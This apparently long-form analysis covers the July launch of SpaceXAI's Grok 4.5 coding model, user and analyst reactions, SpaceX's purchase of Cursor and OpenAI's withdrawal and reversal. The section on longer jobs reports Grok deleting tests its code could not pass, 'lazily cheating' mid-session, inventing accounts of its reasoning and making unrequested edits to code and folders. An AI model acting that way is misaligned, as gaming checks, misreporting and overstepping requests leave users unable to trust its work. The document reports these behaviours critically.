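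Some of this agreement came from reading the same price list. A commenter on Hacker News asked why anyone would choose a "cheaper" model that still cost more than OpenAI's Codex on a $200 monthly plan, a fair question since subscribers don't pay by the token. Others pointed to Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they considered about as good and much cheaper. One commenter concluded that Grok was neither the best at anything nor the cheapest, and Osmani thought that was a reasonable expectation. He mistakenly gave $0.31 as the cost of a coding task. That was the cost of a task on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Artificial Analysis's coding tasks cost about eight times as much.

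Early users in Cursor's forum feedback thread, *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, were struck by the model's speed. By mid-month, Mihai_Cracan was complaining in *Cursor Grok 4.5 seems quite slow* about the version that Cursor sold as fast. A staff member replied that the company had been trying to keep up with demand since launch, and a later post said the model was working well again. The model's speed therefore depended partly on how busy the servers were.

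Cursor's subscribers disagreed about whether the model was cheap. In the thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one wrote that a morning of planning and debugging had used very little of the monthly allowance, and another that Grok had used it up faster than any other model. Longer conversations, higher effort settings and the faster, more expensive version could all explain the difference. Replies also contradicted each other about which of two monthly allowances Grok drew on, so some users had no easy way to work out what they were spending.

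### Longer jobs and unrequested changes

The blog post *Grok 4.5: xAI Finally Did It*, published on the day of the release, praised the model for following its instructions over a dozen steps and for leaving alone files that nobody had mentioned. It described no task in which this had happened, and an afternoon is too short to learn much about how a model behaves on long projects.

When Cursor user RayGraham wrote *Grok 4.5 really tires me out*, he or she had used the model almost exclusively for seven to ten days and was just over halfway through an 18-phase project. The model kept guessing instead of looking at working code in the same project, and it repeated mistakes within a single conversation. It also deleted tests because its code couldn't pass them, which is a crude form of reward hacking, and RayGraham had to argue at length before it identified the code as the problem. RayGraham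 already had a mature set of written rules for agents, so a careless setup is an unlikely explanation.

A Cursor employee replied that Grok had "a lot of room to grow" in following instructions. Cursor had helped train the model and was selling it, so this admission counts for more than another complaint would.

Latent Space reported that Teortaxes, a commentator on X, praised Grok 4.5 as excellent but noticed it "lazily cheating" 247,000 tokens into a session, about halfway through the model's context window. Cursor capped the window at 256,000 tokens, so its users would have reached the limit at around the same point.

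In *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, a user who found the model "sloppy and hasty" posted a reply in which Grok wrote that it had guessed and then invented explanations of how it had reached its answer. That account deserves the same caution as the apology to Claude. In the user's other example, which is easier to trust, Grok was asked to rename something and also rewrote a calculation, then offered to undo the extra change.

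The deleted folders in AIX Caijing's test, the rewritten modules on Hacker News and this rename on Cursor's forum were all unrequested changes. Some users liked the initiative. One, who was modernizing a large content management system, reported that Grok detected it was on the wrong branch (a separate line of work on the code), moved its changes to a new one and submitted them for review. Another time it switched branches when it was already on the right one. But the same user praised Grok's small, precise edits, the opposite of what the critics described.

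Unconnected people doing different work reported overstepping, which makes it a believable weakness. Their reports don't establish how common it was or whether it was worse than in other models. On Artificial Analysis's test of office work, Grok 4.5 broke rules about as often as GPT-5.5.

### A place among other models

Developers on different sites also ranked Grok 4.5 similarly. One experienced commenter on Hacker News put it at the lower end of the same tier as Opus. On X, the AI researcher who posts as omarsar0 thought it was not quite as good as Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, but added that it didn't need to be if developers combined several models.

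Schmalbach, a freelance developer who had earlier dismissed Grok, reached much the same position in *Grok is back*, though he said he had not yet run Grok 4.5 himself. If money were no object, he would probably still start with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 on a "really nasty" coding task. In Grok 4.5's favor, he argued that Cursor put it in front of working programmers and that an agent's value depends partly on how many attempts a developer can afford.

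At the costs Artificial Analysis measured, four attempts with Grok 4.5 cost as much as one with Fable 5. Extra attempts help when failures are partly random and the developer can quickly recognize a good result. They help little if the model makes the same mistake every time, as RayGraham found. Schmalbach also thought Anthropic was taking a risk with its own customers. Claude Code had felt like a flat-rate service, but using Fable 5 now meant buying credits or paying by the token.

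Many Cursor users combined models. One had GPT-5.5 direct Grok agents to split up oversized files, which cut one file from about 2,200 lines to 240. Knight planned to use Grok as a cheap assistant to a more expensive model. Others had Grok direct a cheaper model. A user in *Is cursor grok 4.5 better than composer 2.5* had Grok write plans for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own smaller model, to carry out, and found Grok better than Sonnet 5 at planning.

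Users agreed less about whether Grok was better than Composer. One reported that Grok had fixed bugs at the first attempt after Composer had failed, and another reported the reverse. A third found Grok faster but too literal, with shallow plans that skipped important details. RayGraham worried that no other model could interpret Grok's terse plans, although several users were passing them to Composer without trouble. Differences in projects and in how users wrote prompts could explain all of these results, and nobody ran the two models repeatedly on the same job.

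### Distrust of the scores

Many developers were skeptical of SpaceXAI's benchmark results. Even a Hacker News commenter who was enthusiastic about the price added "unless they gamed them" when discussing the scores. Another asked for proof that the model was not a modified Chinese one, but offered no evidence that it was.

About a year before Grok 4.5, Every tested Grok 4 and found that it did well on benchmarks but was not useful enough for Every's engineers to use daily. Its change of mind about Grok 4.5 is therefore more persuasive than praise from a first-time user.

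Some commenters thought the accidental use of Cursor's code in the training data proved that the company had inflated its results. Others replied that Cursor had left the affected benchmark out of its charts. One defended the choice of DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, arguing that their answers were not public and a model was unlikely to have memorized them. However, Latent Space reported that OpenAI had just audited SWE-Bench Pro, found 30% of its tasks broken and withdrawn its recommendation of the test. This makes every company's SWE-Bench Pro scores less reliable, including the comparisons in which Grok 4.5 trailed.

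### Files, safety and the owner

A week after the launch, developers learned that running Grok Build in a folder could upload the entire folder to SpaceXAI's cloud storage (Willison, 2026). One user who had started it in a home directory said it uploaded passwords, private documents and the keys used to log in to other computers. SpaceXAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had collected.

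On 15 July SpaceXAI also published Grok Build's source code. Willison used Claude Code to explore its 844,530 lines and found remnants of the upload code, which seemed to be switched off. He had seen no official explanation for the uploads. The company said it had respected the choice of users who turned uploading off, and that it had stopped keeping data by default on 12 July.

The fault was in the harness, so it has no bearing on how well Grok 4.5 writes code. One user on Cursor's forum cited the incident and ruled out using Grok until there was something concrete on privacy. A staff member replied that Grok Build was a separate product and that the incident did not change how Cursor handled data.

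Osmani called for more openness about safety, citing reports of harmful content from Grok and attention from regulators in a couple of countries. He wrote that trust and safety were part of the product. The model card SpaceXAI later issued included little about governance.

Some people refused to use the model because of Musk. One commenter on Hacker News would sooner quit a job than use one of his products. Some objected on moral grounds, citing his politics or his part in cutting US foreign aid. Others had practical objections. One commenter called Grok a supply-chain risk because Musk had used X against companies he disliked, for example by demoting links to Substack. Another could not trust a model for business if its owner was adjusting its answers to suit a political view. This worry had a basis in Grok 4's behavior. Willison noted in July 2025 that it sometimes searched for Musk's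 posts before answering controversial questions.

Many others were impatient with these objections and wanted to discuss the model. One who disliked Musk still rated Grok above Google's models for the uses that mattered most. The objections affected who tested the model, though they are not evidence about its quality. The hands-on reports came mostly from developers who were at least willing to give Musk's company a chance.

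Cursor's forum was a partial exception, because some of its users got Grok without choosing it. Staff confirmed in *Sloppy Cursor GROK 4.5* that a promotion had made it the default in new chats, even for people who had been using Sonnet. One subscriber had switched off every Musk model in the settings, but each time he reached his GPT-5.5 limit, Cursor turned Grok back on and moved him to it. After the sixth time, he wrote that neither he nor his company would fund Musk's businesses, and that he would give up Cursor if necessary.

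## What analysts made of the model and the Cursor purchase

Analysts were concerned that Cursor, which sells many companies' models, might not treat them equally once one of those companies owned it. The Cursor subscriber whose settings kept returning to Grok had run into this problem. Analysts also judged Grok 4.5 itself, mostly within a day or two of the launch and from published prices and scores. Research firms sell reports and advice to businesses, so a much-discussed launch can also help them find clients.

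### Early judgments of the model

Anand Joshi of JP Data was the most cautious analyst and thought it too early to call Grok 4.5 a game changer. According to Le Monde Informatique, he expected its low token use to appeal to businesses but left developers to judge whether it coded better than its competitors. Early hands-on reports found that it did not, though developers liked its speed and price.

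Constellation Research put the model on a par with Opus 4.8 on launch day, using SpaceXAI's own material. Techzine's *Grok 4.5 challenges the coding frontier* was more precise, placing Grok 4.5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall, well short of Fable 5, and likely to fall behind GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis's index supports all of these assessments.

Martin Peers of The Information focused more on the company than on the model's scores. He called SpaceX "late to the party" with both Grok 4.5 and a tool it had released a week earlier for building AI agents that answer customers' phone calls. Firms such as Sierra already sold similar tools. Still, he took the two products as a reminder that SpaceXAI was trying to build an ordinary AI business as well as renting out computers.

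According to NeuronFeed, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia guessed that SpaceXAI wanted to keep Cursor popular with developers. He thought lower token costs would help the company compete but probably wouldn't draw large companies away from the platforms they already used. NeuronFeed is an unreliable source for his views, since it placed SpaceX's stock market listing after the launch, when the listing came almost four weeks earlier.

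Evan Bailyn was more pessimistic in June. His company, First Page Sage, tracks how often businesses turn prospects into customers. He told Fortune (2026) that he didn't expect Grok to become a front-runner in the business market, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held nearly all of it. Fortune published this the day before SpaceX moved to buy Cursor. Bailyn was judging a chatbot that came with X, so Su's doubts are more relevant to Grok 4.5.

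Two other analysts thought the price mattered most. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research (2026) described Grok 4.5 as a "good enough" model for companies alarmed by their token bills. He expected them to use Claude for the hardest work and Grok for large volumes of routine work, and he asked whether a price war would follow. Jim Lundy of Aragon Research, in *SpaceXAI Disrupts AI Market Economics*, wrote that competitors would probably have to cut their prices and advised buyers to renegotiate their contracts.

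Neither mentioned GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released the day Shah's article appeared and could offer to customers who might otherwise leave over cost. Lundy's practical advice was better than his forecast. He told companies to try Grok 4.5 on their own work and count the tokens it used. This made sense because Artificial Analysis had found that list prices were a poor guide to the cost of a task. But he oddly announced a "structural shift" in the market while telling readers to verify the claims behind it.

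### Judgments after testing

Joshi, Su, Shah, Lundy and Constellation Research did not report running the model. GitHub (2026) ran Grok 4.5 before adding it to Copilot, its coding assistant, on 28 July. GitHub found the model strong on command-line programming, and especially good at using several tools at once and "taking direct action". It recommended the model for exploring code, getting past obstacles and doing urgent jobs.

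GitHub published no scores and was selling the model, so its praise is weak evidence of quality, though it matches what developers had found. The tendency to act directly that GitHub praised is probably the same trait that annoyed users when Grok rewrote code they had not asked it to change.

Osmani, who was not selling the model, also thought the engineering was strong, but he advised anyone evaluating it to consider where their data and users were. He and GitHub both gave advice about particular uses, which helps a buyer more than a general ranking against Opus.

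### What each company brought

Cursor had about 50,000 business clients, according to Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*, which describes them as the biggest gain from the purchase. SpaceX was used to selling rockets to a handful of government buyers and had no sales force that could have won so many software customers from scratch.

Cursor's users also produced the records of programming work used to train Grok 4.5. Shah called this data Grok's "secret weapon". Handy AI wrote that no other leading AI company had released a model trained jointly with a code editor's maker on records of professional developers' work.

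Cursor also had a harness and experience training models to work in it, but it needed computing power, and SpaceX had plenty. Quartz (2026) described the development of Grok 4.5 as an exchange of data and computing power.

Together, these could form a loop in which a better model attracts more use, more use produces more records, and SpaceXAI trains the next model on those records. Shah thought this could help Grok catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in market share.

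The argument is plausible, but in July there was little evidence for the loop. SpaceXAI and Cursor had released only one jointly trained model, so nobody could tell whether records from people using Grok 4.5 would improve its successor.

Competitors could also build their own feedback loops. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex, so both can learn from how developers use their models, as far as customers' privacy settings allow. Cursor's records were unusual because its users worked with models from many companies. SpaceXAI could use those records to see which kinds of work programmers preferred to do with Claude or GPT. That advantage would shrink if those models were no longer available in Cursor.

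Forrester had a different reservation, about SpaceX as a supplier to large companies. A programmer who likes Cursor can get it into a company, but large contracts usually require account managers, technical support and confidence that the supplier will still be interested in five years. Cursor was also built for software development, while Forrester thought big companies wanted a platform for running agents in every department. It advised them to watch SpaceX as "a signal, not a supplier". Forrester sells advice to such companies, and its article did not discuss Grok 4.5.

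### What Composer 2.5 had already shown

Before Grok 4.5 came out, Cursor had shown that it could train a competitive coding model. It built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download and modify. As DeepLearning.AI described in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Kimi further on a large body of code and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding short and elegant answers as well as successful ones.

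Cursor made two changes from the previous version, Composer 2. When the model used a tool wrongly, engineers added a hint about better choices and taught it from the corrected attempt. They also used 25 times as many artificial tasks, mainly to make the training harder. In one kind of task, the model might have to delete a feature from an app and clean up what was left behind without breaking the rest.

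Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65). These scores come from an earlier version of the index, so they can't be compared with Grok 4.5's 76. Composer 2.5 cost far less to run, averaging $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum effort setting.

When Artificial Analysis ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Cursor's harness, both scored below Composer 2.5. This suggests that Composer did well partly because it was trained for that harness, which would help SpaceXAI as long as its customers used Cursor.

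Composer 2.5 is good evidence that Cursor could improve an existing model, but not that it could make a leading one from scratch, since Moonshot had done the first and most expensive part of the training. SpaceX could supply that part, with its own base model and the computers to train new ones. This is the best argument that the two companies had something to gain from each other.

But Cursor arguably needed Grok less than SpaceX needed Cursor. DeepLearning.AI argued that Cursor needed only a model that solved programmers' problems quickly and cheaply, not one that was good at everything. The standard version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A job with 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $0.75, compared with $2.60 for Grok 4.5. According to NeuronFeed, the companies meant the two models to complement each other,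 with Grok trained on a broader range of material. Some Cursor users already had Grok write plans for Composer to carry out.

### A shop owned by one of its suppliers

On launch day, Clubic asked what Cursor would lose by giving up its neutrality. When SpaceX dropped the Cursor name in December, Ehsan wrote in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026) that neutrality had been part of Cursor's appeal.

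In the blog post *xAI Cursor*, written when SpaceX had only an option to buy Cursor, Auld called the deal a "death knell". When a developer chooses Claude, Cursor passes the request to Anthropic and receives the answer, so Cursor's owner could use the logs to study how a competitor's model performs on real work. Auld expected that, rather than allow this, Anthropic and OpenAI would cut Cursor off, as Anthropic had already done with the coding tools OpenCode and OpenClaw. Cursor's users would then be left with Grok and Composer, and those who wanted a choice of models would move to an independent harness.

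The precedent makes this more than speculation. Auld also pointed out that switching was becoming easier because coding harnesses were converging on the same small set of features. If developers can get much the same tool elsewhere, the choice of models matters more.

There were reasons in July to think the break might not come soon, or at all. Cursor brought Anthropic and OpenAI paying customers, and a company that withdrew its models would risk losing some of those customers to Grok. Both companies had kept selling to Cursor after it began competing with them by offering Composer. A contract could forbid SpaceX to train on their models' answers, although they would have to trust SpaceX to obey it.

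GitHub is a partial counterexample, because it added Grok 4.5 to Copilot even though its owner, Microsoft, makes its own AI models. A coding tool can therefore offer models from its owner's rivals if both sides profit. But Microsoft's line of models was still new, while Musk was openly trying to overtake Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, so those two companies had more reason to be wary of SpaceX than of Microsoft.

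Shah and Lundy both advised companies to use several models and stay free to switch. This advice helped Grok 4.5 by giving companies a reason to try a cheap newcomer alongside Claude, but it also made an editor tied to one supplier less attractive. Cursor could ease customers' concern by continuing to offer every leading model on equal terms, though the promotion that made Grok the default for people who had been using Sonnet was a poor start.

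The loop Shah described depends on the same customers. SpaceXAI gets fewer records if they leave, and those records cover fewer models if rivals withdraw. Grok would then have to be good enough to keep people in Cursor without rival models, and in July most developers who ranked it treated it as one model among several.

Supporters of the partnership better explained why SpaceX wanted Cursor, but critics had the stronger argument about what could happen to Cursor afterwards. Neither side had much evidence, because SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. Auld's forecast later proved right about OpenAI, which decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models in November, according to IDC (2026).

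### Anthropic's landlord and competitor

SpaceX was also renting data center capacity to Anthropic. JBizNews' *Musk's xAI Launches Grok Build, Targeting Anthropic's Claude in AI Coding Race*, published in May, reported that analysts, whom it did not name, compared this with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, whose customers include Amazon's competitors. The comparison is useful because SpaceX could earn money when developers chose Grok, and also when they chose Claude, if Anthropic needed more computers to serve them.

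SpaceX depended on Anthropic, its tenant, much more than a large cloud company usually depends on one customer. Forrester put the Colossus complex at 555,000 GPUs, and SpaceX's prospectus put Anthropic's share at about 325,000. If the two figures cover the same sites, Anthropic was renting nearly 60% of the total. Anthropic would also soon be able to leave at short notice.

The lease gave both companies a reason to be careful. Anthropic would have angered SpaceX, which owned computers it badly needed, if it had abruptly withdrawn Claude from Cursor, and SpaceX would have risked losing Anthropic's rent if it had used the lease to hurt a rival. Anthropic therefore had more reason to keep supplying Cursor than OpenAI, which had no reported lease with SpaceX. This is an inference from the companies' interests, since they had not announced any link between the lease and Claude's place in Cursor.

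Grok 4.5 was unlikely to reduce the rent SpaceX collected from Anthropic by much in the short run. Anthropic had been rationing access because it couldn't meet demand, so it could still use all its computing capacity if some programmers switched to Grok.

### Wall Street's targets and the share price

Investment banks were more enthusiastic about SpaceX than industry analysts were about Grok. Banks that help sell a company's shares normally wait a while after the listing before publishing research on it. SpaceX's quiet period ended on 7 July, the day before Grok 4.5 came out, and almost all of these banks recommended buying the stock, Troise reported for the Associated Press in *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026).

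The table compares some of the price targets with the previous day's closing price of $160.42. The Morgan Stanley figure also appears in The Irish Times' *SpaceX wins bullish recommendations from Wall Street banks* (2026). The closing price and the Goldman Sachs and UBS targets come from Zhao (赵), in *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX*.

| Bank | Target | Implied gain | Helped lead the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
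| Goldman Sachs | $205 | 28% | Yes |
| UBS | $210 | 31% | No |
| J.P. Morgan | $225 | 40% | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | 87% | Yes |
| Raymond James | $800 | 399% | No |

The targets cover different periods. J.P. Morgan's was for the end of 2027, while Raymond James expected the stock to reach $800 "eventually". Morgan Stanley also gave a pessimistic value of $75 and an optimistic one of $600, a range too wide to justify relying much on its central figure.

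Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan had just led the sale of the company's shares, so they had a commercial interest in its success. In mid-June, before the quiet period ended, the Chinese financial site that published Zhao's article had reported price targets of only $60 to $190.

Morgan Stanley valued SpaceX largely as a company that would build AI infrastructure and sell AI services to consumers and businesses, while J.P. Morgan emphasized SpaceX's lead in rocket launches. Both banks were assessing the whole company's prospects over many years, not Grok 4.5, which the public could not yet use.

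Investors were less impressed than analysts. SpaceX had sold its shares at $135 in June, and they had risen by more than 56% by the time it announced the Cursor purchase on 16 June, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). That put them at about $210. On 7 July they were trading at around $150, even though nearly all the new research recommended the stock.

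Even a sharp move in SpaceX's share price on launch day would have been weak evidence about the model, since most of the company's revenue came from its Starlink satellites and much of its expected growth depended on the unfinished Starship rocket. The share price affected how much the Cursor purchase would dilute existing shareholders, because SpaceX was paying a fixed $60 billion in stock. It would have to issue about 286 million new shares at $210 a share, or 400 million at $150.

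## What customers, rivals and later models showed

On Friday 10 July, two days after Grok 4.5 came out, Musk told Tesla's employees in a memo to switch to Grok "when possible", because its tokens cost less than its competitors'. He also asked engineers to email him their opinions of the model. The Information first reported the memo, and Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* covered it with some scorn. Tesla's engineers were heavy users of coding agents, so their choices could have been a good test of the launch-week judgments if Musk, who runs both Tesla and SpaceX, had not told them to switch.

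### Tesla's spending limit

Tesla was already trying to cut its AI bill. The Information's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push* reported that software engineers had often been using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week. From 6 July, employees needed approval to spend more than $200 a week. Some teams had ranked employees by token use, according to *曝特斯拉紧急限流AI开支* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story on the portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

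Beta versions of xAI's products did not count toward the limit. Electrek described the exemption as covering Grok in general, which would be broader, since Grok 4.5 was no longer in beta when Musk sent his memo. The limit favored Grok even without an exemption. At the average costs Artificial Analysis measured on its coding tests, $200 would pay for about 17 tasks with Fable 5 in Claude Code, 39 with GPT-5.5 in Codex or 80 with Grok 4.5 in Grok Build.

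Four people familiar with AI use at Tesla told The Information that Grok was unpopular and that many employees chose Claude. Phoenix relayed their account on 3 July, five days before Grok 4.5's release, so they were describing older models and at most a few days of private testing. The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week* reports that Tesla had put models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor on one internal platform, Bottle Rocket, so access probably doesn't explain the preference. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) had reported much the same about SpaceX, where some engineers were slow to adopt Grok, and about xAI itself, where some staff wrote code with Claude.

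These reports are good evidence that Musk's own engineers disliked the earlier Groks. After the launch, Electrek used them as if they were about Grok 4.5, arguing that Tesla's staff "kept picking Claude" when they had the choice. It also called Musk's order self-dealing because the order sent a public company's money to another of his businesses. That objection holds whichever model is better. Electrek's claim that Grok 4.5 is "cheaper because it's worse" is weaker, since Artificial Analysis had found the model about level with GPT-5.5 on coding at half the cost.

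Musk wrote that Anthropic's Fable "is definitely better than Grok 4.5" but that most tasks don't need a model that strong. Many developers had come to the same view on their own.

If Tesla's use of Grok rose after 10 July, the increase would show only that employees were following instructions or had used up their allowance, not that they thought Grok was better. Their use of Claude would be more informative, because an engineer who asks a manager for permission to spend more on Claude when Grok is free must think the difference is worth the trouble. Electrek had no usage figures for either model. In an earlier article, it argued that a company that needs spending limits to win users for its own product can't have much confidence in it. That is a fair criticism of Grok's exemption from the limits, but Tesla also had an ordinary reason to limit spending.

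Other companies were also trying to limit their AI spending. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April and then limited employees to $1,500 a month, according to the Phoenix summary, and Meta, Amazon and Walmart had set limits or told staff to use cheaper models. This supports Neil Shah's view in July that companies alarmed by their token bills would want a "good enough" model. It doesn't show that they chose Grok, since OpenAI and several Chinese companies also sold cheap models.

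### What Cursor's revenue shows

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August. Each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, Ehsan reported. For accounting purposes, SpaceX paid $42.5 billion and granted a further $23.4 billion in share awards that employees earn by staying. The total of $65.9 billion is more than the $60 billion in the headlines, and over a third of it is pay for future work. SpaceX had good reason to spend heavily on keeping Cursor's staff after losing xAI's founders.

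Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days from the closing to the end of September, according to SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator, cited in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), another Phoenix report. That is equivalent to about $4.6 billion a year. Cursor was clearly a large business that had kept its customers through the first weeks of the new ownership. But they were paying for Claude, GPT and Composer as well as Grok, so the total is weak evidence of demand for SpaceXAI's own models.

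It is even harder to judge Grok by the results of SpaceX's AI segment. The segment's third-quarter revenue was $7.6 billion, up 830% from a year earlier, but Cursor contributed only 8% of it. Anthropic, a rival, was paying SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter to rent data center capacity. If SpaceX counts that rent in the AI segment, about half of the segment's revenue came from Anthropic.

There is little direct evidence of how much developers used Grok inside Cursor. In IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), published on 3 September, the analyst Arnal Dayaratna wrote that Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.6, had gained "meaningful adoption" among Cursor's users and concluded that the model was underrated. He gave no numbers, and the model was only three weeks old. Cursor had also made Grok 4.5 the default for some users in July, and if it did the same with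 Grok 4.6, some of the model's users had not actively chosen it.

In September, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, according to Hart (2026) in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*. He did not say how the other 95% was divided among Claude, Composer, Grok and other models.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Truell was playing down the loss of OpenAI's models. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed. Until the cutoff, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, including the forthcoming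 Astra.

OpenAI attributed the decision to its experience with Musk's companies. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A developer's session in Cursor might contain hundreds of steps in which GPT reads files, chooses tools and fixes its mistakes. A competitor could train a model on that record and reproduce some of GPT's skill without access to its weights.

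IDC pointed out that OpenAI had not accused Cursor itself of anything, but thought OpenAI had grounds for concern because one company now owned both Grok and a tool that produced a large, well-organized stream of GPT's answers. Auld had warned of nearly the same thing in the spring, writing that Cursor's owner could use its logs to study competitors' models.

OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex, because developers who wanted OpenAI's best models in a polished harness would have one fewer place to find them. OpenAI did not mention this motive in its statement, but it is compatible with the reason the company gave. The admission under oath makes that reason credible, though a company without its own coding agent might have settled for stricter contract terms.

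Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API key, a code that lets OpenAI identify a customer and bill them directly. Cursor subscribers normally pick GPT from a menu and pay through their subscription. With a key, they would need an OpenAI account, pay for every token and be limited to the models that Cursor supported in this way. Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of Cursor's most convenient features worked only with models that Cursor itself supplied. Keys would also benefit OpenAI by giving it a direct contract with each customer, which would make misuse easier to trace.

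Musk said he "couldn't care less" about the decision, and Truell used the 5% figure to suggest that Cursor could manage. But 5% of traffic could come from a larger share of users. The Cursor subscriber who had GPT-5.5 direct a team of Grok agents, for example, would have produced mostly Grok traffic while depending on GPT for the planning. IDC thought the loss would weaken Cursor and increase the pressure on SpaceX to improve Grok.

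### Why Anthropic stayed

Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor, even though a competitor was taking over the AI code editor. IDC compared this with Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, another editor that sold Claude to programmers. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy the company.

IDC's explanation, which it offered as an inference, was that Anthropic needed SpaceX's computers. This fits the companies' interests in July, when Anthropic was short of computing power, but other reasons are possible. Cursor may have been a much more valuable customer than Windsurf, and OpenAI's departure would leave Claude with less competition on Cursor.

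### The reversal in December

OpenAI reportedly extended Cursor's access past the 12 November cutoff without setting a new end date. At the start of December, it made a new agreement with SpaceX to keep its models available, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) and a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

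Auld's forecast therefore looks much less accurate in December than it did in September. He correctly predicted that the purchase would make a major supplier distrust Cursor, and why. But he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to leave, and Anthropic never did, while OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI's reversal also removed the reason for IDC's prediction that Codex would benefit from the withdrawal. Cursor's customers still spent three months unsure whether they could keep using GPT on the same terms, which is a drawback of buying a tool whose owner competes with its suppliers.

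By the time of the new deal, SpaceX had renamed Cursor. On 30 November it became Grok Build, the name of SpaceXAI's own command-line agent. The product looked less neutral under the new name, but it kept its code editor, its users' sessions and its models from other companies. Truell, by then a senior vice president at SpaceX's AI unit, promised that it would be "continuing to double down" on model choice.

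Much of the technology under the new name was still Cursor's. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that the product kept the harness that had made it popular, and the old command-line Grok Build now ran on Cursor's agent framework. SpaceXAI had trained and tested Grok 4.5 with its own harness in July, and less than five months later was replacing it with the one it had bought. This supports the analysts who thought SpaceX needed Cursor for more than its data.

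SpaceX advertised the renamed product, which had been rewritten from scratch, as three to ten times faster. The more detailed announcement described the new window for managing agents, still in public testing, as three times faster. Users could import their Claude Code settings and continue conversations begun in Claude Code or Codex. SpaceX was evidently trying to win developers from Anthropic and OpenAI while still selling those companies' models.

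### Grok 4.6 and the talk of a comeback

Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's newest model for exactly five weeks, until Grok 4.6 superseded it on 12 August at the same prices and with the same context window. SpaceXAI had trained the new model for longer and with additional material on reasoning, technical subjects and engineering, according to Le Monde Informatique's *SpaceXai lance Grok 4.6*.

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The index's scale had almost certainly changed since July, when Grok 4.5 scored 54, so the seven-point difference is not a reliable measure of improvement. Sol had scored 59 and Fable 5 had scored 60 in July, so a 61 on that scale would have put Grok 4.6 ahead of both, but Axios reported that it was even with Sol and just behind Fable 5. Comparing each Grok model with Sol on the same date is more reliable. Grok 4.5 was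 five points behind Sol in July, and Grok 4.6 had closed that gap by mid-August.

Axios treated this as a comeback for both Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had also released new models that week. It credited the two men with "defying early obituaries"; many people had written Musk off in the spring. Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at the investment firm iCapital, told Axios that a company could succeed without having the strongest and most expensive model. But John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic."

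Clubic was warier than in July, when it ran a headline saying that xAI wasn't dead. Bada (2026), in *Grok 4.6 s'invite à la table d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, asked whether the new model was bluff ("esbroufe") or marked Musk's return to favor in AI, and stressed that SpaceXAI had chosen, compiled and published the figures itself. That was a good reason to distrust the selection of tests, especially after the corrections to Grok 4.5's model card, but not to distrust the score of 61, which Artificial Analysis published independently.

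The two articles disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Axios also reported that the leading labs remained ahead and had stronger models they had not released. Le Monde Informatique, which relied on the same index, noted that Fable 5 and Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 still led on several specialized tests. "Bluff" was too harsh for a model that an outside firm had placed level with OpenAI's, and "comeback" was fair if it meant returning to the contest and not winning it. (Bada also wrote that SpaceXAI had absorbed Cursor two months earlier. The purchase closed the day after the article appeared.)

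### Grok 4.7

Musk promised that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". SpaceXAI released it nearly six weeks later, on 21 September, again at the same prices. It had a larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning that favored tasks lasting many hours.

The table shows the scores SpaceXAI published. All are percentages except the AA Briefcase scores, which are ratings. Datacurve measured Grok 4.5's DeepSWE score, and Artificial Analysis measured its Terminal-Bench score.

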